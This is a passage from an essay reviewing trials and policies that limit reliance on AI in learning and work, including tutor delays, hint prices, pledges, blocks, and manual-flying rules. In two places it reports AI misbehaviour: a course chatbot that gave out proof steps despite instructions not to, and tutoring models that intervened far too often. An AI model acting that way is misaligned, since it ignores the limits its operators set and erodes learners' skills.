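Bastani suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint, or limiting how many hints they can request in a session. The chess trial tested neither idea. A trial in Berlin tested a much longer delay, and students did worse with it.

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text. Another could also question an AI tutor throughout, and a third could do so only after the first 10 minutes. Everyone then answered 25 multiple-choice questions without the text or the tutor, earning €0.25 for each correct answer. The researchers had predicted that the delay would help.

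| | No tutor | Tutor from the start | Tutor after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reading time before the first question to the tutor | – | 5.7 minutes | 11.2 minutes |
| Questions to the tutor | – | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Test score, compared with no tutor | – | +0.34 SD | +0.13 SD |
| Confidence in that score, compared with no tutor | – | +0.20 SD | +0.22 SD |

Students did 0.21 SD worse with the delayed tutor than with the undelayed one. This difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066), and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.4 SD. The advantage of the delayed tutor over no tutor could also be due to chance. So the trial is fairly good evidence that the delay didn't help much, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

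Fischer and colleagues attribute the lower scores of students who had to wait for the tutor to how they used it. These students sent a burst of questions when the tutor opened, then asked fewer and fewer. Students who had the tutor from the start asked little at first and more as they went on, so they could clear up a confusing passage before reading further. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test the effect of the bursts separately from the wait. The students who waited also had the tutor for 10 minutes less, but they asked at least as many questions, so a shortage of help doesn't obviously explain their lower scores.

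The students had little opportunity to use this tutor as a shortcut because they couldn't finish early or open other websites, and the tutor could explain the text but couldn't take the test for them. The chess button, by contrast, did the task the players were trying to learn. A delay may help only where AI can do the exercise rather than just explain it, but no trial has compared the two situations directly.

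Students might have chosen an even longer lock for themselves. When the researchers asked how long someone should read before using the tutor, students who had used it said about 15.5 minutes on average and the others said 17. Students who had the tutor from the start waited less than six minutes before using it and got the best results. Those who had to wait did worse but were about as confident, so experience with the delay had not taught them that it wasn't helping.

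The trial doesn't show whether easily distracted students need a lock more than others. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.50 SD among students who cared relatively little about avoiding boredom, and by almost nothing among the rest. But these estimates pool students who had the open tutor with those who had the delayed one, and compare them all with students who had no tutor.

### Learning modes and how to get round them

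AI companies have added softer limits to their own products. In 2025 OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT, which asks questions and offers hints before it gives answers, and Google and Anthropic introduced similar modes for Gemini and Claude. Students had to select these modes, and they could switch ChatGPT's off in the middle of a conversation. That year OpenAI also began reminding users to take a break during long sessions, but they could dismiss the reminders. These features work like a personal pledge, because users can bypass them within seconds.

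People can also set a daily time limit for an assistant's app on their phones, but Apple's version has the easy override that Lukoff and colleagues describe.

Students may be able to get answers without even leaving a learning mode. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) studied a course on mathematical proof at Carnegie Mellon University, where a chatbot was instructed to ask guiding questions and not to give final answers or complete steps. In one conversation, a student replied that they didn't know and asked to be told. The chatbot supplied a step, and when the student demanded the answer, it supplied more of the proof. The chatbot used a 2024 model from OpenAI, and newer models may follow such instructions more reliably.

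Chen and colleagues also tested a much longer delay in the course than the one in Berlin. They randomly gave 75 students access to the chatbot and a separate feedback tool after the first midterm, while 78 others had to wait until after the second. Students with early access scored 2.56 points higher on their homework, but the groups did not differ significantly on the second midterm, which everyone took without AI. Students were free to use other AI tools for homework, so many of those waiting may have used ChatGPT instead, which would make any effect of the delay hard to see.

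Once everyone had access, students who sent the chatbot 100 more messages scored about 3 points lower on the third midterm, after accounting for their earlier exam scores and their confidence in their own ability. Use of the feedback tool, which commented only on proofs that students had written and submitted, was not linked to lower scores. But students chose how much to use each tool, and those who were falling behind might have turned to the chatbot more.

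An assistant that must wait for a complete attempt may also judge better whether to help. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that watched a simulated student work through 1,500 problems and decided when to step in. The models intervened on 90 percent of the problems, on average after seeing less than a fifth of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 intervened on 98 percent of the problems the student would have solved alone. When the models could see the whole attempt and whether it was right, they intervened on fewer than 3 percent of those problems.

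People who played the teacher on a set of brain teasers stepped in later and less often than the models, and were more likely to give a hint than a full solution. The simulated student was a small language model, so the experiment can't show how much human students would have learned, but it suggests a problem with Poulidis's recommendation to let the system control when it helps. The chess app relied on an engine that could identify the important positions, whereas a language model tutoring in another subject might offer help at nearly every moment.

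### Locks that open with effort

A learning mode becomes a harder commitment if users have to do some of the work themselves before they can leave it. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with 398 people who wrote an essay on the four-day working week. In one group, the assistant started in a mode based on Gemini's Guided Learning and would write text for people only after their own draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. A language model checked the draft, and a circle on the screen filled up as people made progress.

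Each person in a second group got the same unlocking time as someone in the first, regardless of what they had written. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of having to think from the effect of having to wait. A similar design could have separated the effect of choice from the effect of extra help in the chess trial. A third group wrote with an ordinary chatbot, and a fourth wrote without AI.

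People who had to earn access spent longer writing than those with the ordinary chatbot, and sent more messages to the assistant than either of the other two groups with AI. Everyone then looked for errors in eight AI-written passages without help. People who had earned access finished this task faster than those who had waited for it, and identified about as many flawed passages. They did not take significantly longer than any other group on the two tasks combined.

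These benefits are modest. The passages drew on the same four source summaries as the essay, so people who had spent longer writing may simply have known the sources better. Nobody had to write a second essay alone, which would have been a better test of whether the lock preserved a skill. The researchers also recruited the group that only waited later, instead of assigning everyone at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

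Unlike simple answer-first software, this lock checked that people had written something relevant. But a student could easily meet this requirement by pasting in an argument from another assistant.

Making people commit to an answer first doesn't always leave them better at the task. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which 552 US adults practiced judging health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, while others started with the evidence. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without an AI answer, and those who had started with the evidence did no better. Their odds of a correct judgment were about 21 percent lower, though this difference could be due to chance. If those who had seen the AI's answer first were right 70 percent of the time, the others would have been right about 65 percent of the time.

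### Charging for help

Charging a price for each AI request discourages use without ruling it out, much like the moderate penalty that let the programming student use AI on bad days. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested such a price with 124 adults, using the six-object ordering puzzles described earlier. Participants solved some puzzles alone, then worked for 20 minutes with or without a simulated AI, and finally worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points. Solving a puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents.

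| | No AI | Expensive AI | Cheap AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a request | – | 2.7 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Average number of requests | – | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Later gain in correct objects per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Later time per puzzle | 92 seconds | 87 seconds | 112 seconds |

People asked for help twice as often when it was cheap. This difference is uncertain because it is statistically significant only under a one-sided test, a lenient test that assumes in advance which group would ask more. How often people asked varied widely, and 33 of the 82 who could use the AI never did.

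The prices may have mattered because they affected how worthwhile it was to buy a full solution. Five revealed positions are enough to complete a puzzle, and buying them would leave half a point of profit at the lower price but only a tenth of a point at the higher one. A small charge for each question might similarly stop a student from having AI do a whole assignment, while barely affecting her use of it for an occasional hint.

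In the final test, right after practice, people who had been given easy access to AI help placed as many objects correctly as the others but took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than people who had worked without AI. This difference is statistically clearer than the difference in requests. It suggests that easy access to help made people slower to develop a quick method, although nobody checked whether they caught up later.

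Participants who spent a larger share of their time working alone before their first request improved more. Once Wu, Belem and colleagues accounted for this, the number of requests was not linked to improvement. This seems to favor a rule like the student's 30 minutes of trying first over a cap on questions. But participants chose when to ask, and those who waited longer may have been more interested in the puzzles.

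Participants in this experiment did not choose the price. A person who wanted to put a price on their own AI use could agree to pay a friend for each question they ask the assistant, but they would have to report every question honestly.

### A pledge in a programming course

The study that inspired the programming student's rule is the only one here in which people wrote their own limits. In autumn 2025, Padiyath and colleagues introduced a "GenAI Contract" in a Python course with 217 students at a US public university. The course allowed students to use AI if they disclosed it.

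In the second week, students wrote down what they wanted from the course and at least one rule for using AI. The form suggested a sentence saying what they would do, when and why. Some rules required students to try alone first, for between 5 and 40 minutes. Others allowed AI only when no teaching staff were available, or only for explaining concepts. Students revisited their rules after each of two midterms, in weeks 5 and 11. They earned a little credit for completing the forms, whatever they wrote, and nobody enforced the rules.

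Of the 185 students who completed the final reflection, 58 percent said the contract had changed how they thought about using AI, and 25 percent said they already had a settled approach. About one in eight had forgotten the contract between reflections, and 11 percent had abandoned their rules under pressure, usually from deadlines. These groups could overlap.

These figures probably understate how often the rules failed. The researchers counted what students mentioned in open-ended answers, and 32 of the 217 never completed the last form. Students also had some reason to be positive about the exercise, because they were writing to the staff who taught them.

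Students who changed their thinking did not necessarily use less AI or learn more. The course had no control group without a contract, and Padiyath and colleagues didn't compare exam scores. Some students had not tried to limit their AI use. One planned to have AI find solutions because, in the student's view, programmers would work that way in their jobs anyway. Another wanted only to pass the course and get a well-paid job.

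The contract seems to have been most useful to students who had never thought about how to use AI. Padiyath and colleagues connect this with psychological research on "if-then" plans, which help people start a new behavior but are less effective against an established habit. If this explanation is right, a pledge would work best before students come to rely on an assistant. Each year, more students will arrive at university already relying on one.

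After trying the researchers' soft commitment, students suggested ways to make it somewhat stricter. Several wanted weekly reminders, like the regular letters that accompanied the successful study agreement in Germany. One proposed a tool that would ask questions before giving any code, and another suggested a "screen limit" on AI.

### Blocking AI altogether

The strictest limit so far comes from a trial about loneliness rather than skill. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They asked about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

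Of the 263 people in the two-week group who stayed until the end, 81 percent complied fully. If everyone who dropped out of that group is counted as having broken the rule, the figure falls to 70 percent. But people who complied earned $80, which a student who blocks her own assistant would not, and the researchers had invited only those who said they would accept $40 a week to abstain. The extension also couldn't detect whether someone used a different assistant on a phone, so the researchers relied on what people told them about that.

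The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 SD. Zhao and colleagues think more time spent socializing may have contributed, though their analysis of this was exploratory. About 8 percent of the two-week group's answers about how their social lives had changed mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Blocking AI may therefore not always lead to more unaided practice, since a student who asks a classmate to fix her code doesn't learn to fix it herself. Time spent working did not change detectably.

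Two weeks after the block ended, people in the longer group felt 0.18 SD more competent, though Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether they were. They also reported using AI less than the one-day group did. The ChatGPT records of those who shared them showed no significant difference, so the block may have changed people's perception of their AI use more than it changed their use.

Smaller studies have looked at what people do without AI. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers kept diaries for four days without language models, which exposed gaps in how they worked. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* comes closer to comparing soft and hard commitment. Participants spend one period with a block they can bypass and another with a full block, and do thinking tasks in a laboratory.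 The university has closed recruitment but hasn't announced results. All participants seem to get the two blocks in the same order, so the effect of practice at the tasks could be mistaken for an effect of the stricter block.

No published trial appears to have offered people a binding limit on their own AI use and counted how many accepted. The 40 percent of chess players who would have chosen no tips and the student who asked for a screen limit suggest some demand, but none of them were held to that choice. Take-up in the trials of phone limits and savings accounts ranged from 11 to 89 percent, which is too wide a range to predict how many people would accept a limit on AI.

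A programming course could run such a trial fairly easily. It would offer a randomly chosen half of the students a lock on their assistant, record who accepted it, and compare the two halves' scores on a supervised exam. The Python course already had two such exams. But with 217 students, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 SD or more. If half of those offered the lock accepted it, and the offer had no effect on the others, the lock would have to raise the scores of those who accepted by about 0.8 SD to produce that difference. Several courses would therefore need to take part.

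## Peer pressure and agreements to hold back together

Suppose the programming student gets a lock on her assistant, and it works. She may still regret it if her classmates keep using AI, because employers and graduate schools will compare her marks with theirs. This problem comes from competition rather than weak self-control, so a stricter lock won't solve it.

### Why holding back alone can be a mistake

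In the earlier example, doing an exercise herself was worth 4 to the student in the long run, and leaving it to the AI was worth 0. Now give her perfect self-control (a β of 1) and a classmate with the same preferences. If only one of them uses AI, that person gets the better mark, which is worth 6, and the other loses 6 by falling behind. If both make the same choice, neither gets ahead. Her payoff comes first in each cell:

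| | Classmate works alone | Classmate uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| She works alone | 4, 4 | −2, 6 |
| She uses AI | 6, −2 | 0, 0 |

A student gains 2 by using AI, whatever her classmate does. He is in the same position, so both use it and get 0, although both would get 4 if they worked alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If she locks only her own assistant, she drops from 0 to −2. She would accept a lock that took effect only if his did too.

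The result depends on how much the better mark is worth. If the winner gained 3 and the loser lost 3, each would do better by working alone, and they wouldn't need an agreement.

If getting ahead of a classmate who works alone is worth only 3, but falling behind still means losing 6, she prefers to work alone when he works alone (4 against 3) and to use AI when he uses it (0 against −2). The two students then only need to trust each other to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also need a penalty of more than 2 for using AI, because each would gain by breaking the agreement.

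### What parents would buy and what they would ban

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, looked for this kind of pressure among parents. In their two main experiments, 1,992 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom stated the most they would pay for three months of a premium AI plan, worth $60, for their child's education. One parent in every 100 would receive either the subscription, if their figure was higher than a randomly drawn sum, or that sum in cash. Parents therefore had nothing to gain by giving a false figure.

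Each parent gave four dollar figures, for the cases where 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI. In the first experiment, with 993 US parents, the average rose by $1.83 for every 10 percentage points, from about $17 at 20 percent to about $28 at 80 percent, an increase of more than 60 percent.

The researchers told all these parents that AI improves students' writing while they use it. They also told a randomly chosen half about the Turkish trial described earlier, in which students who had practiced with plain GPT-4 did worse on a mathematics exam without it. This news lowered parents' estimates of AI's effect on thinking skills by about 16 percentage points, so on average they expected harm instead of a benefit. It lowered what they would pay by only 36 cents, well within the margin of error, but the share who would prefer that no student used AI rose from 44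 to 57 percent.

As far as the researchers could tell, parents' response to peer use didn't come from taking it as a sign of quality. In a later experiment with 674 parents, the researchers told some that 40 percent of teenagers in their state used AI and told the others 80 percent. Parents who heard the higher figure didn't rate the AI product significantly better.

The finding that bad news leaves demand unchanged is less certain. In the second experiment, with 999 parents, the researchers didn't mention AI's benefits to anyone, and the news about skill loss cut demand by about $4, or nearly a fifth. It also made parents about a third less responsive to what other teenagers did. Warnings may therefore work when nothing reminds parents of what their child could gain now.

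The response to peers may also be somewhat exaggerated. Parents entered all four figures on one screen, which may have suggested that their answers should differ. Only half of the people who were asked a comprehension question about the payment procedure passed it, and the researchers excluded the rest.

### What a preference for a ban shows

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues describe their results as a rat race in the 2026 PNAS version of *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*. In their account, parents buy AI because others do, while increasingly favoring restrictions. The pattern fits a collective trap, but there is a simpler explanation for part of it. Parents risked no money by saying they preferred a ban, whereas the figures they gave for the subscription could cost them money. News may change people's answers more easily when no money is at stake.

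Parents were also asked whether they would prefer both a ban on AI for all students and a return to how students learned before. They weren't offered a middle option, such as the hint-giving tutor that avoided most of the loss in Turkey. A parent who said yes might still vote against a ban at their own child's school, or ignore one. Parents who support a ban would also mostly be restricting their children rather than themselves.

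The reasons parents gave suggest that some are in a trap. The researchers asked 458 parents why they let their teenager use AI although they would prefer that no student did. The most common reason, given by about 20 percent, was the pressure to keep up. Others allowed AI only outside schoolwork or under supervision, which is largely consistent with their preference, and 11 percent said they didn't or couldn't control what their child did.

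It is unclear whether trust alone would be enough for these parents to hold back together. In a survey of 200 parents, most said they would be unlikely to let their child use AI if nobody else in the class did, which suggests that many would keep to an agreement if others did. Yet parents in the first experiment would still pay about $17 on average when only 20 percent of teenagers used AI. That average includes parents who simply like AI. Some parents would therefore probably hold back if others did, while others would want AI regardless, and an agreement would have to bind both groups.

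### The erosion of shared knowledge

People who use AI can also harm others without competing with them. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community whose members need two kinds of knowledge. A doctor, for example, has to understand both diseases in general and what is wrong with a particular patient. Working on a hard case teaches her about both. She is rewarded for treating the patient, but the general lesson mostly benefits other doctors, so she puts less effort into learning than would be best for everyone.

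The model assumes that knowledge about a particular case is useless without general knowledge, and that AI gives advice on particular cases but adds nothing to general knowledge. Good advice therefore gives people less reason to work cases out for themselves, and the community learns less.

The stock of general knowledge, X, changes from one period to the next like this:

1/X′ = 1/(X + L) + Σ²

L is what the community learns in the period, and Σ² measures how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. Suppose Σ² is 0.1 and X is 5. If L is also 5, then 1/X′ is 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, so X stays at 5. If AI advice reduces L to 2, X falls to about 4.1 in the next period and would settle near 3.6 if L stayed at 2. But in the model, L falls further, because people with less general knowledge get less out of studying a particular case and so put in less effort. This reduces the stock even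 more.

How far the stock of general knowledge falls depends on how strongly people's effort responds to the reward for learning. If the elasticity is below 4, the stock settles at a lower level. If it is above 4, meaning that a 10 percent cut in the reward reduces effort by more than a third, the community has a tipping point below which general knowledge disappears completely. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and once AI is accurate enough, the knowledge disappears no matter how much there was at the start. Even when the elasticity is below 4, improving AI beyond some level of accuracy makes people worse off in the long run.

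A personal commitment device doesn't help here, because one person's learning makes no noticeable difference to the stock of general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues instead consider a regulator who can add random errors to the AI's advice. When the elasticity is above 4, the best policy is to suppress the advice completely until general knowledge has recovered, then allow it again with a permanent cap on its accuracy. The initial suppression is unnecessary if knowledge is still plentiful, and if too little is left, even a complete ban can't restore it.

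This policy is best only if welfare is measured as a long-run average, which ignores any temporary phase, however long. People who needed advice during the moratorium would be worse off, and under the cap some patients would get worse advice than the AI could give. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) also describes gentler remedies. Public forums and open repositories that spread what people learn always help in the model. Mandatory training keeps people learning even when AI advice is good, so AI reduces shared knowledge but doesn't eliminate it.

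Nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, expect it to vary widely, because licensing, liability and reputation keep doctors and lawyers learning even when a machine answers well. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's cohorts are identical and never overlap, and argues that overlapping generations would change its results on stability.

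The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge looks even weaker, since AI systems already predict protein structures and prove theorems. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider an AI that contributes a fixed amount of new knowledge each period. The stock of shared knowledge then never reaches zero, though it still falls as the AI's advice improves. But an AI that gives better advice would probably also discover more, so shared knowledge could grow or shrink. The original assumption is more plausible in fields where nobody can quickly check whether a new claim is right.

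The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. According to Kallel and El Louadi, questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have stopped working through problems in public, but they may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company wikis.

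*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026) presents a second model with a related conclusion. In it, each person has good reason to use AI, but later AI systems learn from AI-generated material and become less accurate and less varied, so widespread use can leave everyone worse off. In both models, a school that kept its own students off AI would solve very little, because the knowledge at stake is shared by a much larger community.

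### Where groups have held back together

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked US college students to put a price on closing their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks, with real money at stake. The students priced leaving alone, leaving when other participants at their university were also paid to leave, and having all participants' accounts closed at once, including their own.

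The researchers' later summary, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, gives these averages for TikTok users:

| Situation | Average value to a user |
|---|---|
| Keeping TikTok while others stay | $55 |
| Keeping TikTok while others leave | $39 |
| Having everyone leave, including themselves | $24 |

So the average user would pay to close everyone's account but would want $55 to quit on their own. In the 2023 version, 64 percent of TikTok users and 48 percent of Instagram users would have been better off without the platform. Users of map apps wanted to keep them, so a general dislike of technology doesn't explain the result. These results are stronger evidence of a trap than the parents' answers about a ban, because students had money at stake in both choices.

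The $39 figure suggests that an agreement to leave wouldn't hold by itself. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the average user would rather stay on TikTok than leave without being paid, even if the others left.

The students' answers also don't show what would happen if they left together. The researchers promised to carry out the joint closure only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of this at about 45 percent.

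Australia has tried to keep young teenagers off social media by law. According to the Becker Friedman Institute brief *Why Bans Fail* (2026), only about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied. Teenagers would think it worthwhile to comply only if about two-thirds of their peers complied too, so the brief predicts that compliance will fall further.

School phone bans have changed behavior much more. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) compared changes at US schools that bought magnetically locked pouches with changes at similar schools that had not. Students carry their phones in the pouches all day but can't use them. Teachers at the schools with pouches reported that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61 to 13 percent. Phone activity on school grounds, measured with location data, fell by about 30 percent by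 the third year, though this figure also counts adults' phones and phones that are merely switched on.

Over the first three years, the average effect on students' test scores was close to zero, and the researchers can rule out a gain of more than about 0.008 standard deviations. Scores rose by about 0.024 standard deviations in high schools, mainly in mathematics, and fell by about half as much in middle schools. Students didn't report paying more attention in class, and attendance didn't improve.

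The pouches raised suspensions by about 16 percent in the first year, perhaps because schools punished students for breaking the new rule or because students found other ways to misbehave. The increase faded in later years. Students' well-being fell by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first year but was 0.16 standard deviations above its expected level by the second year after adoption.

*The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) found somewhat better results in one large Florida district with a weaker rule, which required students to keep phones silent and out of sight. The study compared schools where students had used phones more before the ban with schools where they had used them less. Test scores improved in the second year, by around 0.6 percentile points according to Allcott, Baron and colleagues. Figlio and Özek think that fewer unexcused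 absences may explain much of the improvement. The national study found no such change in attendance, so this explanation may not apply elsewhere. Results from other countries are also mixed. Scores were higher after bans in England and Rio de Janeiro, but there was no academic effect in Sweden.

These phone bans show that a rule covering everyone can sharply reduce use, even though students tend to oppose it. They are a poor guide to how a ban on AI would affect learning, because a student without her phone may just talk to a friend, while one without AI has to do the exercise herself or leave it undone.

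### What makes an agreement hold

People are more likely to keep an agreement if others can see when they break it. A teacher can see an unlocked phone, and researchers can detect phones from their location signals. AI use leaves much less trace. One parent in the experiment wrote that her daughter "uses it without my knowledge at school", and homework done at home is even harder to observe. A classmate who suspects that others are cheating can't easily check, so it is hard to build the trust that would hold some groups together.

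In the payoff table, using AI gains a student 2, so a school that catches 90 percent of users can deter them with a penalty of a little over 2.2. If the school instead catches 5 percent of users and wrongly accuses 1 percent of those who worked alone, the penalty must exceed 2/(0.05 − 0.01) = 50, more than twelve times what the exercise is worth to the student. Honest students would then lose 0.5 each on average, and the few who were wrongly accused would lose 50.

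A few people who break the rule can also undo an agreement based on trust. Suppose the students from the earlier example, who gain 3 from getting ahead and lose 6 from falling behind, are in a large class. If a share *s* of the class uses AI, working alone is worth 4 − 6*s* and using AI is worth 3 − 3*s*, so working alone is better only while fewer than a third of the class uses AI. I chose these numbers for illustration, but Australian teenagers seem to have a similar tipping point. Because AI use is hard to see, students may think their class has passed that point when it hasn't. In a class where most people already use AI, an agreement would work only if many of them stopped at once, since the first to stop would fall behind.

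Somebody also has to enforce the rule. Pouches make this easier because teachers no longer have to watch for phones all day, but schools still suspended more students at first. Figlio and Özek report that in Florida the rise was especially large among Black students. A school that tried to enforce an AI rule on weak evidence could easily make such disparities worse. AI also has no equivalent of the pouch, because students often need the same laptop for the assignment and the school has no authority over their own devices at home.

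An agreement has to include the people its members compete with. If one school's students give up AI but apply to the same universities as students elsewhere who still use it, they are in the position of the classmate who gets −2. Bringing in more schools reduces this problem but makes it harder to check that everyone complies.

The accuracy cap in the knowledge model would need far wider cooperation. Kallel and El Louadi point out that no developer has an incentive to make its own product worse. A cap would also need a definition of accuracy that works across many tasks, and governments have few ways to check one another's compliance. They think limits are more feasible within single professions, some of which already restrict how members give advice.

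Schools can avoid much of this policing by making AI use less of an advantage. In the payoff table, each student prefers to work alone, whatever the other does, if the better mark is worth less than 4. A teacher could bring that value below 4 by basing most of the mark on a supervised exam without AI. Nobody would then have to watch what students do at home. But this removes only the pressure from classmates. A present-biased student would still want to hand the exercise to the AI when the time came to do it.

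## Rules by which employers, schools and professions limit AI use

A supervised exam removes much of the advantage of using AI at home, but only if the school keeps the exam. Schools, employers and professional bodies can abandon their own rules under pressure, much as students do, and few have measured the effects of those rules.

### Manual flying

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, has both required and recommended that pilots practice flying without automation. Its 2013 training rule, which airlines had until 2019 to meet, requires pilots to fly certain maneuvers by hand in a simulator, including departures, arrivals and flight without reliable airspeed readings.

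Practice in manual flying is voluntary on ordinary flights. The FAA's safety alert *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) urges airlines to permit and encourage manual flying, at times for the whole departure and arrival. It leaves the decision on each flight to the captain and advises against quotas, such as 10 hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. That evidence doesn't exist yet, so the advice leaves airlines without a minimum, and a captain who is tired or busy can always put off practicing until the next flight.

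A 2013 alert had given similar advice. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA still had not determined whether pilots were flying by hand more often. The auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines. Two discouraged manual flying under normal conditions, and only two analyzed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. One airline restricted hand-flying to "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020), the FAA gave notice that it planned to survey airlines on their response to the 2017 alert.

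European airlines also differ widely in how much manual flying they allow. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reports in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) that some require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA is more cautious than the FAA about manual flying with passengers on board. It recommends, but does not require, that airlines choose suitable conditions for practice and then use flight data to check whether precision suffers.

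Those checks are meant to guide practice in flying by hand, but they could discourage it, because some pilots already avoid it for fear of triggering an alert. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a regional safety group for the Americas, recommends that airlines allow larger deviations when pilots are practicing and reassure them that they won't be punished. The group cites data from three large airlines where pilots flew by hand for an average of less than five minutes per flight.

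Airlines might not welcome a stricter rule. In the survey that Halldale reports, they disagreed about making some manual flying mandatory, and 30 percent admitted they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots could fly manually.

### Exams without AI

An AI ban is easier to enforce in a supervised exam, because it applies for only a few hours and a supervisor is in the room. In the Python course where students wrote their own AI rules, teaching staff enforced a ban during two midterms. The school's main cost is rooms and supervisors. Signs of AI use in the mathematics platform's unsupervised tests suggest that supervision matters.

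Candidates can still rely on automation in a supervised test if the rules are loose. FAA rules allowed various levels of automation in pilots' proficiency checks, and a pilot who conducts these checks told the DOT Office of Inspector General that most candidates turn on the autopilot "as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes. A school that allows laptops in a programming exam would have to make sure the code editor has no built-in AI assistant.

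Unsupervised tests depend on honesty. The New York State Bar Association article *Managing Partners Underscore That Training and Oversight Are Critical* describes a law firm that gives job applicants an invented case and 24 hours to identify the legal issues, and has them certify that they did not use generative AI. This test is easy for the firm to run, but an applicant who wants the job has an obvious reason to cheat.

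### Staged access for beginners

Another law firm in the same article prohibits new lawyers from using AI tools. Its partners can enforce the ban on the firm's systems, but less easily on private phones. Training people this way takes a lot of senior staff time. At the firm with the take-home test, a senior attorney meets new hires daily for six to twelve months to review their work.

For each task, the oil company Shell requires junior staff to frame the problem, test their assumptions and produce a basic analysis before using AI to refine it. Goel, Martin and Kaffe, of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), describe this rule in *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (2026). They say early results include better questions and faster progress toward independent work, but they give no figures and no comparison with juniors who had AI from the start.

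Airbus built a similar sequence into training for its A350. In 2014 it announced that pilots would spend their first simulator session flying by hand, before instructors introduced the automation. In medicine, the schemes described earlier are still mostly proposals, or guidance that nobody enforces.

### AI-free days

Some employers set aside time in which everyone works without AI. On the website No AI Fridays, a writer who uses the title "CEO of HTMX" asks software teams to turn off their coding assistants one day a week, write code by hand and read the documentation themselves. The writer announced the rule for htmx, a software tool for building web pages and the only participant listed on the site. Teams may still use AI tools that review handwritten code, on the grounds that people can learn from the feedback. The site has no way to enforce the rule, and anyone who wants to stop after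 a few weeks may do so.

Goel and colleagues describe a large Indian bank that holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of each month, with case studies and design exercises. A US telecommunications company is introducing a yearly event at which teams have three days to build a working prototype without AI. David Martin of BCG has recommended a week without AI every quarter, according to The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026).

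Set times without AI are easy to schedule, but staff can still save difficult work for a day when they have the assistant. The file-storage company Dropbox is considering memory exercises and puzzles for its staff, according to *«Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников»* (Лубнина, 2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. These seem even less likely to preserve professional skills, because staff wouldn't be practicing their own work.

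France's data protection authority, CNIL, has managers assess how well employees challenge AI output instead of restricting AI use. This gives staff a reason to check answers every day, but a manager who can't do the task well may find it hard to tell a good challenge from a pointless one.

The costs in this table are the obvious ones, since these institutions report no amounts:

| Rule | Who enforces it | Main cost | Evidence of results |
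|---|---|---|---|
| Manual flying on ordinary flights | Airlines, if they choose to; captains decide on the day | More workload, less precise flying | By 2016, the FAA had not checked whether practice increased |
| Supervised exam without AI | Teaching staff | Rooms and supervision | Shows what students can do, but not what the ban achieved |
| AI ban for new lawyers | Partners at the firm | Slower work, senior staff time | None reported |
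| Own analysis first (Shell) | Supervisors and reviewers | Slower work by juniors | Gains reported without figures |
| AI-free day or session | Managers and colleagues | Slower or postponed work | None reported |
| Rating staff on challenging AI (CNIL) | Managers | Time spent on assessment | Gains reported without figures |

### What firms fear and what they plan

BCG surveyed 70 senior executives and found that half already saw skills eroding in their organizations, while more than 60 percent expected a material threat within three to five years. Fifty-three percent were concerned that junior staff would develop more slowly. Only about one in ten firms had a company-wide strategy or targeted initiatives, and a third had never explicitly discussed the problem.

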